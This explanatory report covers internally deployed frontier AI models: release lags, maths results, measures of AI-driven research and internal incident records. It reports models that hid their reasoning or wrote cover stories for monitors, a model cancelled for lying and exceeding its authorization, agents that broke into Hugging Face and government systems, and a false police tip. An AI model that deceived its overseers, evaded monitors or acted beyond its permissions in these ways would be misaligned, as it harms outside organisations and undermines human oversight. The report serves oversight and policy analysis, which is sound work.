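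Only the first definition includes a public model that writes training code, and only the second includes an unreleased model that staff use just to draft sales emails. The definitions also differ on Mythos Preview after Anthropic gave partner organisations access in April. Under the access definition, it stopped being internally deployed, even if Anthropic's engineers kept using it exactly as before. Charnock and colleagues chose their definition to avoid results like that. Theirs is more useful for identifying which models could affect the next one, while the access definition is better for measuring how far a company is ahead of its customers.

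Their definition also has a gap. Its list of privileged tasks includes running a test but not taking one, so it leaves out the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, which were taking a test.

### Why risk and benefit can begin before release

A chatbot that only answers questions has little effect before customers use it, so release is a reasonable point from which to count its harms and benefits. Release is a poor starting point for an agent that can run code on its developer's own systems, because the agent can cause harm or benefit before any customer uses it.

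According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable. Anthropic was worried enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before opening an early version to widespread internal use, to get some assurance that the model wouldn't damage the company's infrastructure. The review went well, but Anthropic found problems in its safety processes once staff were using the model. The system card also describes a few problematic actions by early internal versions.

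An internal model could also harm people who never use it. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model doing AI research could manipulate safety results, insert exploitable flaws into code or poison the training data of its successors. Customers would then buy those successors without knowing that anything had gone wrong.

Benefits can also come before a model's general release. Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and Anthropic gave it to a limited group of organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only.

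Release still matters for misuse because it determines how many people can try to misuse a model. Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available, largely because the model's skills would also help attackers. But Anthropic says its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require this, so a company with an equally capable model and a similar policy could choose to release it.

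### How long models stay inside

Anthropic has published the date Mythos Preview became available to its staff, February 24. For OpenAI's models, outsiders have to estimate the lags from the first public sign that a model existed, so the true ones are probably longer.

On August 1, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's description of the model behind ten new mathematical results as "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. It planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the launch in late September after internal tests, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on November 17 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372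 Maths Problems* (2026) links another, unnamed OpenAI model to a September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids.

| Model | Earliest dated sign of it inside the company | Release | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, start of internal use | April 7, to selected partners only | 6 weeks to partners, no general release |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 1 at the latest | Early September | At least a month |
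| GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | Cancelled, with GPT-6.2 Astra released on November 17 | At least 7 weeks to the replacement |
| OpenAI's unnamed mathematics model | September | None reported by November 24 | Nearly 8 weeks or more |

The last row is the least certain because OpenAI did not name the model when it published the results, so outsiders can't rule out that a version of it has since gone on sale under another name. The Mythos Preview row compares an early version with the finished one that partners received, so it measures how long Anthropic was the only one with a model of that line. Ordinary customers waited longer, until Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, three to four months after its staff had started using Mythos Preview. Fable 5 is a version of Anthropic's next Mythos model with stricter safeguards.

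All four rows cover models that somebody chose to mention or whose cancellation reached the press. There are no dates to record for a model that the company never mentions.

OpenAI said publicly that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about its work. Gangwar, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, gives a harsher account that includes attempts to deceive OpenAI's researchers. Both may describe the same behaviour, but OpenAI's quoted statement doesn't confirm the deception or indicate whether staff kept using the model after the launch was called off.

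Public assessors usually treat the best released model as a proxy for the best one that exists. If progress were smooth, the error would be modest. Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by about 14 points a year, so a two-month release lag would make the estimate a little over two points too low, and a four-month lag nearly five. For comparison, OpenAI's o1 and o3 are 6.5 points apart on Anthropic's version of the index. The error is much larger when a model is well above the trend, as Anthropic says Mythos Preview was, or when the company never releases it.

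Lags this short are also a problem for regulators who rely on the usually quarterly summaries that California's SB 53 requires. A developer could give its staff access to a model the day after one report and start selling it to the public before the next is due. Charnock and colleagues propose a report whenever internal use changes significantly or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

### Mathematical results from unreleased models

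The clearest public evidence of unreleased models comes from mathematics, where outsiders can check a proof without knowing anything about the system that wrote it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on ten research-level problems in February. In May, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose internal model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

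The August results were on problems where nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem. Willison pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Ten solutions from 20 attempts would imply a much more capable model than ten from 1,000.

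OpenAI did say how many problems it had tried for its next and much larger release. On October 6 it published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, from an evaluation that posed about 4,000 problems to the unnamed model. If each group answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about 9% of the problems. The real success rate could be higher, since one group may cover several problems and OpenAI published only what it judged significant. It could be lower if many of the proofs are wrong.

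International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI withheld the prompts, and that the independent group of mathematicians it consulted has not endorsed the papers' findings. Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that others have no Lean version, and that OpenAI acknowledges some of these could contain errors.

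Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7, the day after publication, because of a sign error in one that affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Those 17 are about 2% of the total, but that is a poor guide to the final error rate because specialists had hardly begun to read the papers.

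OpenAI said the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking time. Most results followed one fixed procedure, but two of the most prominent, a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, did not, so the average is a poor guide to how much computing power those two took.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean code. Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function and, through them, the distribution of the prime numbers.

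Lean users spent the next day checking it. They had to establish that the code proved the famous problem and not some easier statement that resembled it. Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they did so:

- Experts had already vetted the wording of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
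- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Several proof-checking programs, some of them by third parties working in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Volunteers ran these programs on an inert copy, so that hidden malicious code could not interfere.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes his own check of the proof, which he ran at the University of Waterloo. The check covered all 175,187 files and the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions. He found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

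The proof is therefore better verified than almost anything else outsiders know about unreleased models, but it is not yet well understood. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide still reduces the argument to 13 hypotheses that it does not prove. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who found the result exciting but "slightly unsatisfying" and said that no human yet fully understands it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize.

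The checks can't show which model did the work. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) noted that the announcement didn't identify the version of Claude. Later press reports called it an internal or unreleased research version, which is plausible, but a proof checker can't confirm it. A finished proof also can't show how many attempts failed, how much computing Claude used or how often Alpöge stepped in. By his own account, he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

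The date of the announcement is also weak evidence of when the model became able to do this. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge asked "Dario", apparently Anthropic's chief executive, whether he could announce the proof, and that there was "a constraint to respect", which Alpöge didn't explain. The release fell in the week of Anthropic's stock-market listing. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" but rejected any cynical reading of it.

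These results show the least that unreleased models can do in a subject where a computer can often mark the answer. An assessor can't infer from them how well the same models would plan a laboratory experiment or attack a network.

### What insiders told Axios

Four days after the Riemann announcement, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources. The sources said Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. They also said some of the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones had hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" to satisfy human monitors.

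Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

The companies' own charts support part of this. They show that OpenAI has an unreleased model with a lower pretraining loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, and that Anthropic has one with a lower loss than Fable 5.2. But they don't show how much more those models can do, so the claim that they are "far more powerful" depends on the sources alone.

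The claim about hidden reasoning is believable because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could hide deliberate errors from a monitor when told to. Mills doesn't describe the tests behind her sources' claim, so readers can't tell whether the unreleased models were told to hide their reasoning or did so unprompted. Only unprompted concealment would be direct evidence that a model is trying to deceive its developers.

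Outsiders cannot check how many employees share these fears. Two dozen sources is many for a leak, but worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones, and some of the sources were outside the companies.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that withholding a model from the public does not remove the danger, and that the company might delay or withhold models despite the expense. Neither reply, as Mills quotes them, confirms or denies the size of the gap between released and unreleased models. International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the article contains no response from executives to the accusation that they would put profit before safety.

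Anthropic's reply is a fair objection to keeping the best models inside the company, and Business Today reports that researchers also see risks in internal testing and use. The policy would also make public evidence much less useful, because companies could still sell products built on their best models, but outside testers could no longer test the models themselves, even after a delay.

### One assessment across four companies

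METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied private information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI, and how fast it was progressing.

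METR focused on the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

METR assessed companies instead of individual models, so it did not have to wait for a release, and it designed the exercise to be repeatable. The exercise is therefore better suited than a system card to assessing models used inside a company. METR also compared its own test results with what the companies told it, which no regulator had publicly done across four companies.

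Companies could redact non-public information or quietly drop out, and METR avoided inviting comparisons between them, so the public report is a poor guide to which of the four had the weakest controls. The findings also became dated quickly, because Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to its staff eight days into the assessment, and GPT-6 Astra and its successors came later. METR expected that rogue deployments could become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

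### What companies could disclose

Charnock and colleagues propose disclosures that would not depend on a visit from METR, sort them into four categories, and weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each.

| Category | What the company would disclose | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, their scores on AI-research benchmarks, their share of internal computing, and large differences in fields such as cyberattack | Outsiders can judge the risk and see how fast internal progress is | Competitors learn about research strategy or a new training run, and may speed up in response |
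| Usage | The tasks models do, how long they work without human steering, and the share of changes to training systems that an expert reviews | Outsiders can estimate how serious an internal accident might be | The company reveals how it works and may attract criticism for light supervision |
| Safeguards | Monitoring and other controls, how staff have tried to defeat them, and results of alignment tests | Experts can spot weaknesses, and others gain some assurance | Details could help an attacker or a misaligned model get round the controls |
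| Governance | Prohibited uses, rules for staff, who has access, and planned responses to worrying behaviour | Outsiders can check whether the company has planned for serious problems and insider abuse | Weak procedures become embarrassing, and staff may examine them less closely to avoid finding any |

Companies already publish something in every category. They routinely publish benchmark scores at release, and Anthropic published detailed results for Mythos Preview even though ordinary customers couldn't use it. OpenAI has said its research team used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Anthropic has said staff used Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of its development. OpenAI has also described how it monitors internal coding agents for signs of misalignment and how employees can raise concerns. Anthropic has disclosed its 24-hour review.

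These statements cover the easier items. An outsider who knows that Codex helped debug a training run still doesn't know how long it worked alone or whether a person checked its changes. Charnock and colleagues give no example of a company that publishes the share of its internal computing that goes to internal models, or the share of changes to its training systems that an expert reviews.

They include the second of those figures among four items to disclose first. The other three are the worrying behaviours a company watches for and its planned responses, how its internal models differ from its public ones, and what safeguards the internal models have. The selection is sensible because none of the four requires a company to reveal how it built a model or the date of its next run. A percentage for expert review would need a clear definition, though, because a company could reach 100% by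 having someone glance at each change.

For more sensitive items, Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a short summary and giving the details to regulators, or to evaluators under a confidentiality agreement. They would also let companies delay publishing how an internal model relates to the public ones. The delay answers the commercial objection fairly well, since a new training run is no longer much of a secret once the model is on sale. The security objection lasts longer because a monitoring system may stay in use across several models. But a company can describe how it trains a model to behave well without explaining how its monitors work. The objection about embarrassment is harder to answer, and Charnock and colleagues concede that a private channel can't stop a regulator from finding a company's practices inadequate.

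They also prefer regular reports to a section in each system card, and the two models that companies held back in 2026 show why. Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages for Mythos Preview, its first for a model without general release. For GPT-6.1 Astra, Bloomberg quoted a sentence from OpenAI about why the company had held it back. If reports were required only at release, a company would not have to publish anything more about a cancelled model, however much it had used the model internally.

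Regular reports would still be hard to verify. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because SB 53 makes them publish a safety framework that regulators can later compare with what happened, but that comparison needs evidence from inside the company. If a developer understated what an unreleased model could do, outsiders would probably learn this only through an accident, a leak or an evaluator with access to the model.

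## How much research inside the companies AI already does

Staff at frontier developers use their models to help build the next ones. If this shortens development time, capabilities and risks could grow faster than past trends suggest. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published figures on how much of this work AI does, but outsiders can hardly check them because they can't count the lines in a company's private codebase or read the staff messages it uses to judge who did what. Each company also chose its own unit, so readers can't compare the figures directly.

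### The published measures

Google's figure in the table comes from its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's figures come from its essay *When AI builds itself*, its post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and staff polls described in Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos de inteligencia*. OpenAI's figures come from *Research acceleration* (2026).

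| Company and date | What the figure measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2026 | New code that AI generated and engineers approved | 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Merged lines of code that the company attributes to Claude | Over 80%, up from low single digits before February 2025 |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Lines merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level |
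| Anthropic, August 2026 | AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26%, up from under 1% in February |
| OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | Eight-hour days of agent running time per day of human work in the research organisation | 3.1 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Having an "automated research intern" | Reached, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Staff estimates of their output compared with having no AI | Median of about 4 times, from 130 people |
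| Anthropic, October 2026 | Informal staff polls on Slack | Up to 12 times faster |

Google's 75% covers the whole company, including products unrelated to AI research. Anthropic's leaders have also said that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% counts only lines merged to production. Both shares depend on how wordy the code is. If Claude writes 300 lines for a job that an engineer would have done in 100, and the engineer writes another 75 by hand, Claude's share of the lines is 80%, but its share of the work is about 57%. Anthropic calls its eightfold figure for lines per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

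Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring research. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working without human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of Anthropic's AI research work is at AL3 or above, and none is at AL5.

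The jump from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate the change, because only work that reaches AL4 counts. If much of the work was already just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of the work to that level. Anthropic also had its own models do the rating, using Slack messages and other internal documents. If their ratings were biased in AI's favor, the figure would be too high. Outside experts could check for this bias by scoring a sample of the same records.

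OpenAI's figure of 3.1 measures how long agents ran, and an agent can run for hours without achieving anything useful. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI defines its "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but the definition doesn't set a success rate. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

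Staff surveys cover the whole job, including work that isn't logged, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. Anthropic expects the true gain in March was somewhat below its staff's fourfold estimate, and cites METR research showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

A survey can also be biased the other way. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate the work of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 49%. The questionnaire also told staff that it was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" a higher risk level. Anthropic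 contacted the five people who first gave a higher answer to clarify, and one of them never directly answered the question. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of outside evidence, including its own tests.

### Why faster coding speeds up research by less

Suppose coding takes 30% of the time in a research project and AI makes it five times faster. Coding then takes 6% of the original time and everything else still takes 70%, so

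speed-up = 1 / (0.70 + 0.30 / 5) ≈ 1.3

Even if coding took no time, the project would go only about 1.4 times faster, an example of Amdahl's law. For the project to go twice as fast, AI would have to make about 63% of the work five times faster.

As Anthropic's staff merged more code, human review became a bottleneck, and people came up with far more ideas than the company could pursue. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer that reads proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site. Computing power is another constraint, because an experiment that needs a week on 1,000 chips still needs that week no matter how quickly someone writes the code.

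The mix of work people do changes, but the formula assumes it stays the same. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic presents it as work that nobody would otherwise have done, so counting it as four years of extra research would be a mistake.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in Tom's Hardware, called *When AI builds itself* a "bait and switch", arguing that Anthropic had demonstrated faster coding under human direction, not a system improving itself. Anthropic accepts that choosing goals is still mostly a human strength, but thinks the gap is closing. To test this, it picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how each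 session had ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026.

In those moments, the researcher's choice had room for improvement. In 127 others, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds were equally common, Mythos Preview would have had the better idea about 42% of the time. That is useful to someone who wants a second opinion, but it doesn't show that the model could run the research.

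### Whether progress has doubled

Another approach is to measure whether the models themselves are improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this with scores that included unreleased models. According to Diario Popular, METR calculated from Anthropic's capability index that progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was that progress had been about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It found that growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though it was very unsure of that share. It found that Anthropic's models still contributed mainly as assistants to researchers.

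Doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research, and the company has looked for a sustained twofold speed-up caused by AI. Before METR's assessment, Anthropic had said it found no such speed-up. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone gives a speed-up of about 1.7. Applying the same share to the ends of the 1.5 to 2.8 interval gives 1.4 and 2.4, so the speed-up caused by AI could be below twofold or well above it.

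METR's staff leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, who judged from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy that the company already seemed to be past the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

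This dispute depends heavily on the baseline. If the index now rises 19 points a year and used to rise 10, progress is 1.9 times as fast. If the earlier pace was unusually slow and 13 points would have been normal, the ratio falls to about 1.5. METR itself raised this possibility, and also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement. A company that judges itself against its own threshold has a lot of freedom in choosing the baseline, and it has incentives in both directions, because fast progress impresses investors but crossing a safety threshold can bring new obligations.

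The evidence from OpenAI is weaker. Pachocki's view that automation explains only a smaller part of the company's 2026 acceleration applies only to pretraining. Naam reads OpenAI's data on real research tasks as roughly flat, while OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose between January and July at several difficulty levels. Both can be right. For example, if success rose from 78% to 81% on one-hour tasks and from 55% to 65% on eight-hour tasks, the longest task the system completed 80% of the time would grow only from just under an hour to a little over one. OpenAI's success rates also exclude all tasks whose outcome its automated classifier rated uncertain, which would overstate the system's performance if those tasks failed more often than the rest.

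### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

A single doubling doesn't mean that progress will keep accelerating. Cunningham, who co-wrote the METR analysis of OpenAI's loss series, and other researchers have examined whether the feedback from better AI to faster research is strong enough to sustain itself. New improvements get harder to find, so progress keeps accelerating only if research speed rises faster than the difficulty. Suppose a company needs 12 months to build a generation of models, and each generation lets its staff work 1.5 times as fast as the one before. If each generation takes 1.2 times as much work as the last, the next one arrives after 12 × 1.2 / 1.5 = 9.6 months and the one after that in 7.7. If each takes 1.8 times as much work, the intervals grow to 14.4 months and then 17.3.

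METR's figure compares two periods, so a one-time jump to a faster but steady pace could produce the same number as the start of a continuing acceleration. thezvi reads the assessment as finding no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, and thinks a naive extrapolation could put full automation less than a year away. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, the part of the report most relevant to whether the acceleration will continue.

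Anthropic thinks gains will most likely compound while people still set the direction. IFP, an American policy institute, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards automated AI research but says that researchers understand much less about how far automation would accelerate capabilities. Experts already disagreed about this before the latest figures came out. At a CSET workshop in July 2025, some expected AI-run research to accelerate capabilities rapidly, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

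### Records that would settle the question

The most direct evidence would be the number of experiments that staff complete with and without AI. OpenAI's count of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company notes that its available computing power had also grown significantly. If experiments per person rose 60% while computing power per person rose 50%, AI and all other factors together would account for only about a 7% increase. A company could separate the effect of AI from that of computing power by giving a new model to a random half of its researchers a few weeks early and holding everyone's computing budget constant. This would measure only the new model's effect relative to the old one, but no one would have to give up AI.

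The second record is how the company divides its computing power. When OpenAI tightened security around GPT-6 Astra in August, computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell 59.2% in a week. The allocation for other models rose 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the loss. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the total, though OpenAI does not state the share. Anthropic reports that safety work took about 6% of its research computing in one July week, and about 12% of the computing for AI-driven research. Regular figures dividing the total between experiments launched by people and by agents would be more useful for judging how much research AI does.

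Outsiders would also need to know how much of the AI's work people check. Mint reports that around 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked every action and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 over the month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human. These figures concern dangerous or suspicious behaviour and don't show what share of changes to the training code an expert read. Charnock and colleagues want companies to publish that share. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether a rise in output reflects better tools or less careful checking.

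The fourth record is progress per unit of computing power. In May, METR recommended that Anthropic report this, along with spending on the various inputs to research. Each quarter, a company could measure how many operations it needs to train a model to a fixed loss. If that number used to halve every 12 months and now halves every six, the company is finding efficiencies twice as fast, however many chips it has bought. It would still have to allow for the number of researchers and the computing power used for experiments before crediting AI with the speedup.

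ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a November post in which McCandlish promised an Anthropic report on the speed of its progress. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is a reasonable argument against describing the techniques behind the speed-up, but a much weaker argument against publishing a halving time.

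## Internal records of incidents and near misses

The AI agents that write code and run experiments at frontier AI developers sometimes do things nobody asked for. In 2026, several of them gained access to other organisations' computers, mostly during tests. Outsiders learn of such an incident only if someone notices it and chooses to disclose it.

A record usually starts when an automated monitor flags an agent's actions, an employee notices something odd in a log, or a victim finds an intruder. Staff then triage the report, deciding how serious it is and whether to stop the agent. They log it, look for the cause, and tell the people affected and sometimes the public. An incident can be missed or dropped at any of these steps.

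### What a useful entry holds

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the causes of incidents into three kinds: problems in the system itself, such as hazardous training data; problems in its surroundings, such as malicious instructions hidden in an email the agent reads; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools the agent could use, so the paper recommends that developers keep all of these.

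One of the smaller incidents of 2026 shows why each field matters. On July 18, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on the Philadelphia police's website with a false tip about an unsolved homicide. In the tip, the sender claimed to remember someone "matching the description", although the page described no suspect. The entries below come from Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* and Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*.

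| Field | What it helps to settle | The Philadelphia case |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Whether other products share the fault | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Task | Whether ordinary use could trigger it | Example tasks on randomly chosen web pages |
| Permissions | Whether the agent broke a rule or nobody had written one | The instructions ruled out logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms |
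| Detection route | Which safeguard worked | Anthropic's review of past transcripts |
| Time to detection | How long the behaviour could have continued | 72 days, from July 18 to September 28 |
| Harm | How urgent the repair is | The police flagged the tip as spam and never passed it to their crime centre |
| Cause | What to repair | Claude seems to have been making up example content, though Anthropic says its view may change |

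The permissions field makes this case look more like a careless test on live websites than an agent lying to the police against orders. A near-miss record also needs to state what prevented the harm, because a company that avoided it by luck has more to fix than one whose safeguard worked.

### How OpenAI missed the early signs

Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, compiled a chronology of the months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On May 12, agents meant to work separately began leaving one another messages on an improvised internal message board. An OpenAI team noticed this that month but didn't understand its significance. On June 27, responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI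 repaired it and resumed the evaluations on July 7, and the attack followed that weekend.

People noticed these events, so detection partly worked, but triage failed. The repair then destroyed evidence, because rebuilding the server wiped the message board. OpenAI has also acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations.

Not For Private Gain concludes that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, though that is easier to say afterwards. To judge the June 27 decision fairly, an outsider would need to know how many similar warnings the responders had handled that month and how many were harmless. One OpenAI employee's remark that "related incidents have been happening for a while" could mean that staff had good reason to worry or that they had got used to the warnings.

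### Who found out, and who spoke first

Hugging Face discovered the attack itself, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, and told the public the next day. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the agents took about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and credentials on four other platforms were compromised.

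After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. TechSpot reports that the incidents involved only six runs. The instructions had wrongly stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access.

That search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. METR has also scanned its own evaluations and reported no evidence that agents had hacked third parties during them (METR, 2026). It called this an initial scan, and the incident Anthropic first missed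 is a good reason to treat the result as preliminary.

| Event | When it happened | Developer found or recognised it | Affected party told | Public disclosure | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | Hugging Face found it itself | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| Claude enters three organisations' systems | From April | July | By September 9 | July 30 | Anthropic |
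| Claude enters a fourth organisation's systems | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 | Anthropic |
| Google's test | May | – | – | September | – |
| Agent accesses a Medicare portal | June 18 | – | September 10 | – | – |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 | Soon afterwards | October 9 | The police and Anthropic, on the same day |

The government did not learn for 84 days that an AI agent had been in its Medicare portal. Google confirmed what had happened in its May test about four months later, in September. The Hugging Face case, the one in which the victim found the intrusion, has the shortest lag in the table. OpenAI might have taken much longer to find it on its own, since it had already missed the signs in May and June.

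Hugging Face's discovery also accounts for some of the other entries in the table. It led to OpenAI's admission, which prompted Anthropic to search. That search found break-ins that had gone unnoticed at Anthropic since January and April. An intrusion that no victim notices may never prompt admissions or searches like these.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added more cases on October 9. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and left the organisations unnamed, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia police gave their own assessment, calling the two-month delay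 "unacceptable". Both assessments can be right, because the tip did little damage but the police could not have known that an AI had written it. Outsiders have only Anthropic's account of what happened at the unnamed organisations.

The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian report that draws on Bloomberg, adds that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website, none of which officials processed. It also reports that the research lab Transluce detected a crude, failed attack on the Education Department's website by agents that were presumably OpenAI's. Outside labs can therefore sometimes detect an incident from traces on the internet, but linking it to a particular company is harder. On the day of Anthropic's report, the Trump administration told AI companies to notify anyone affected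 by incidents involving their models.

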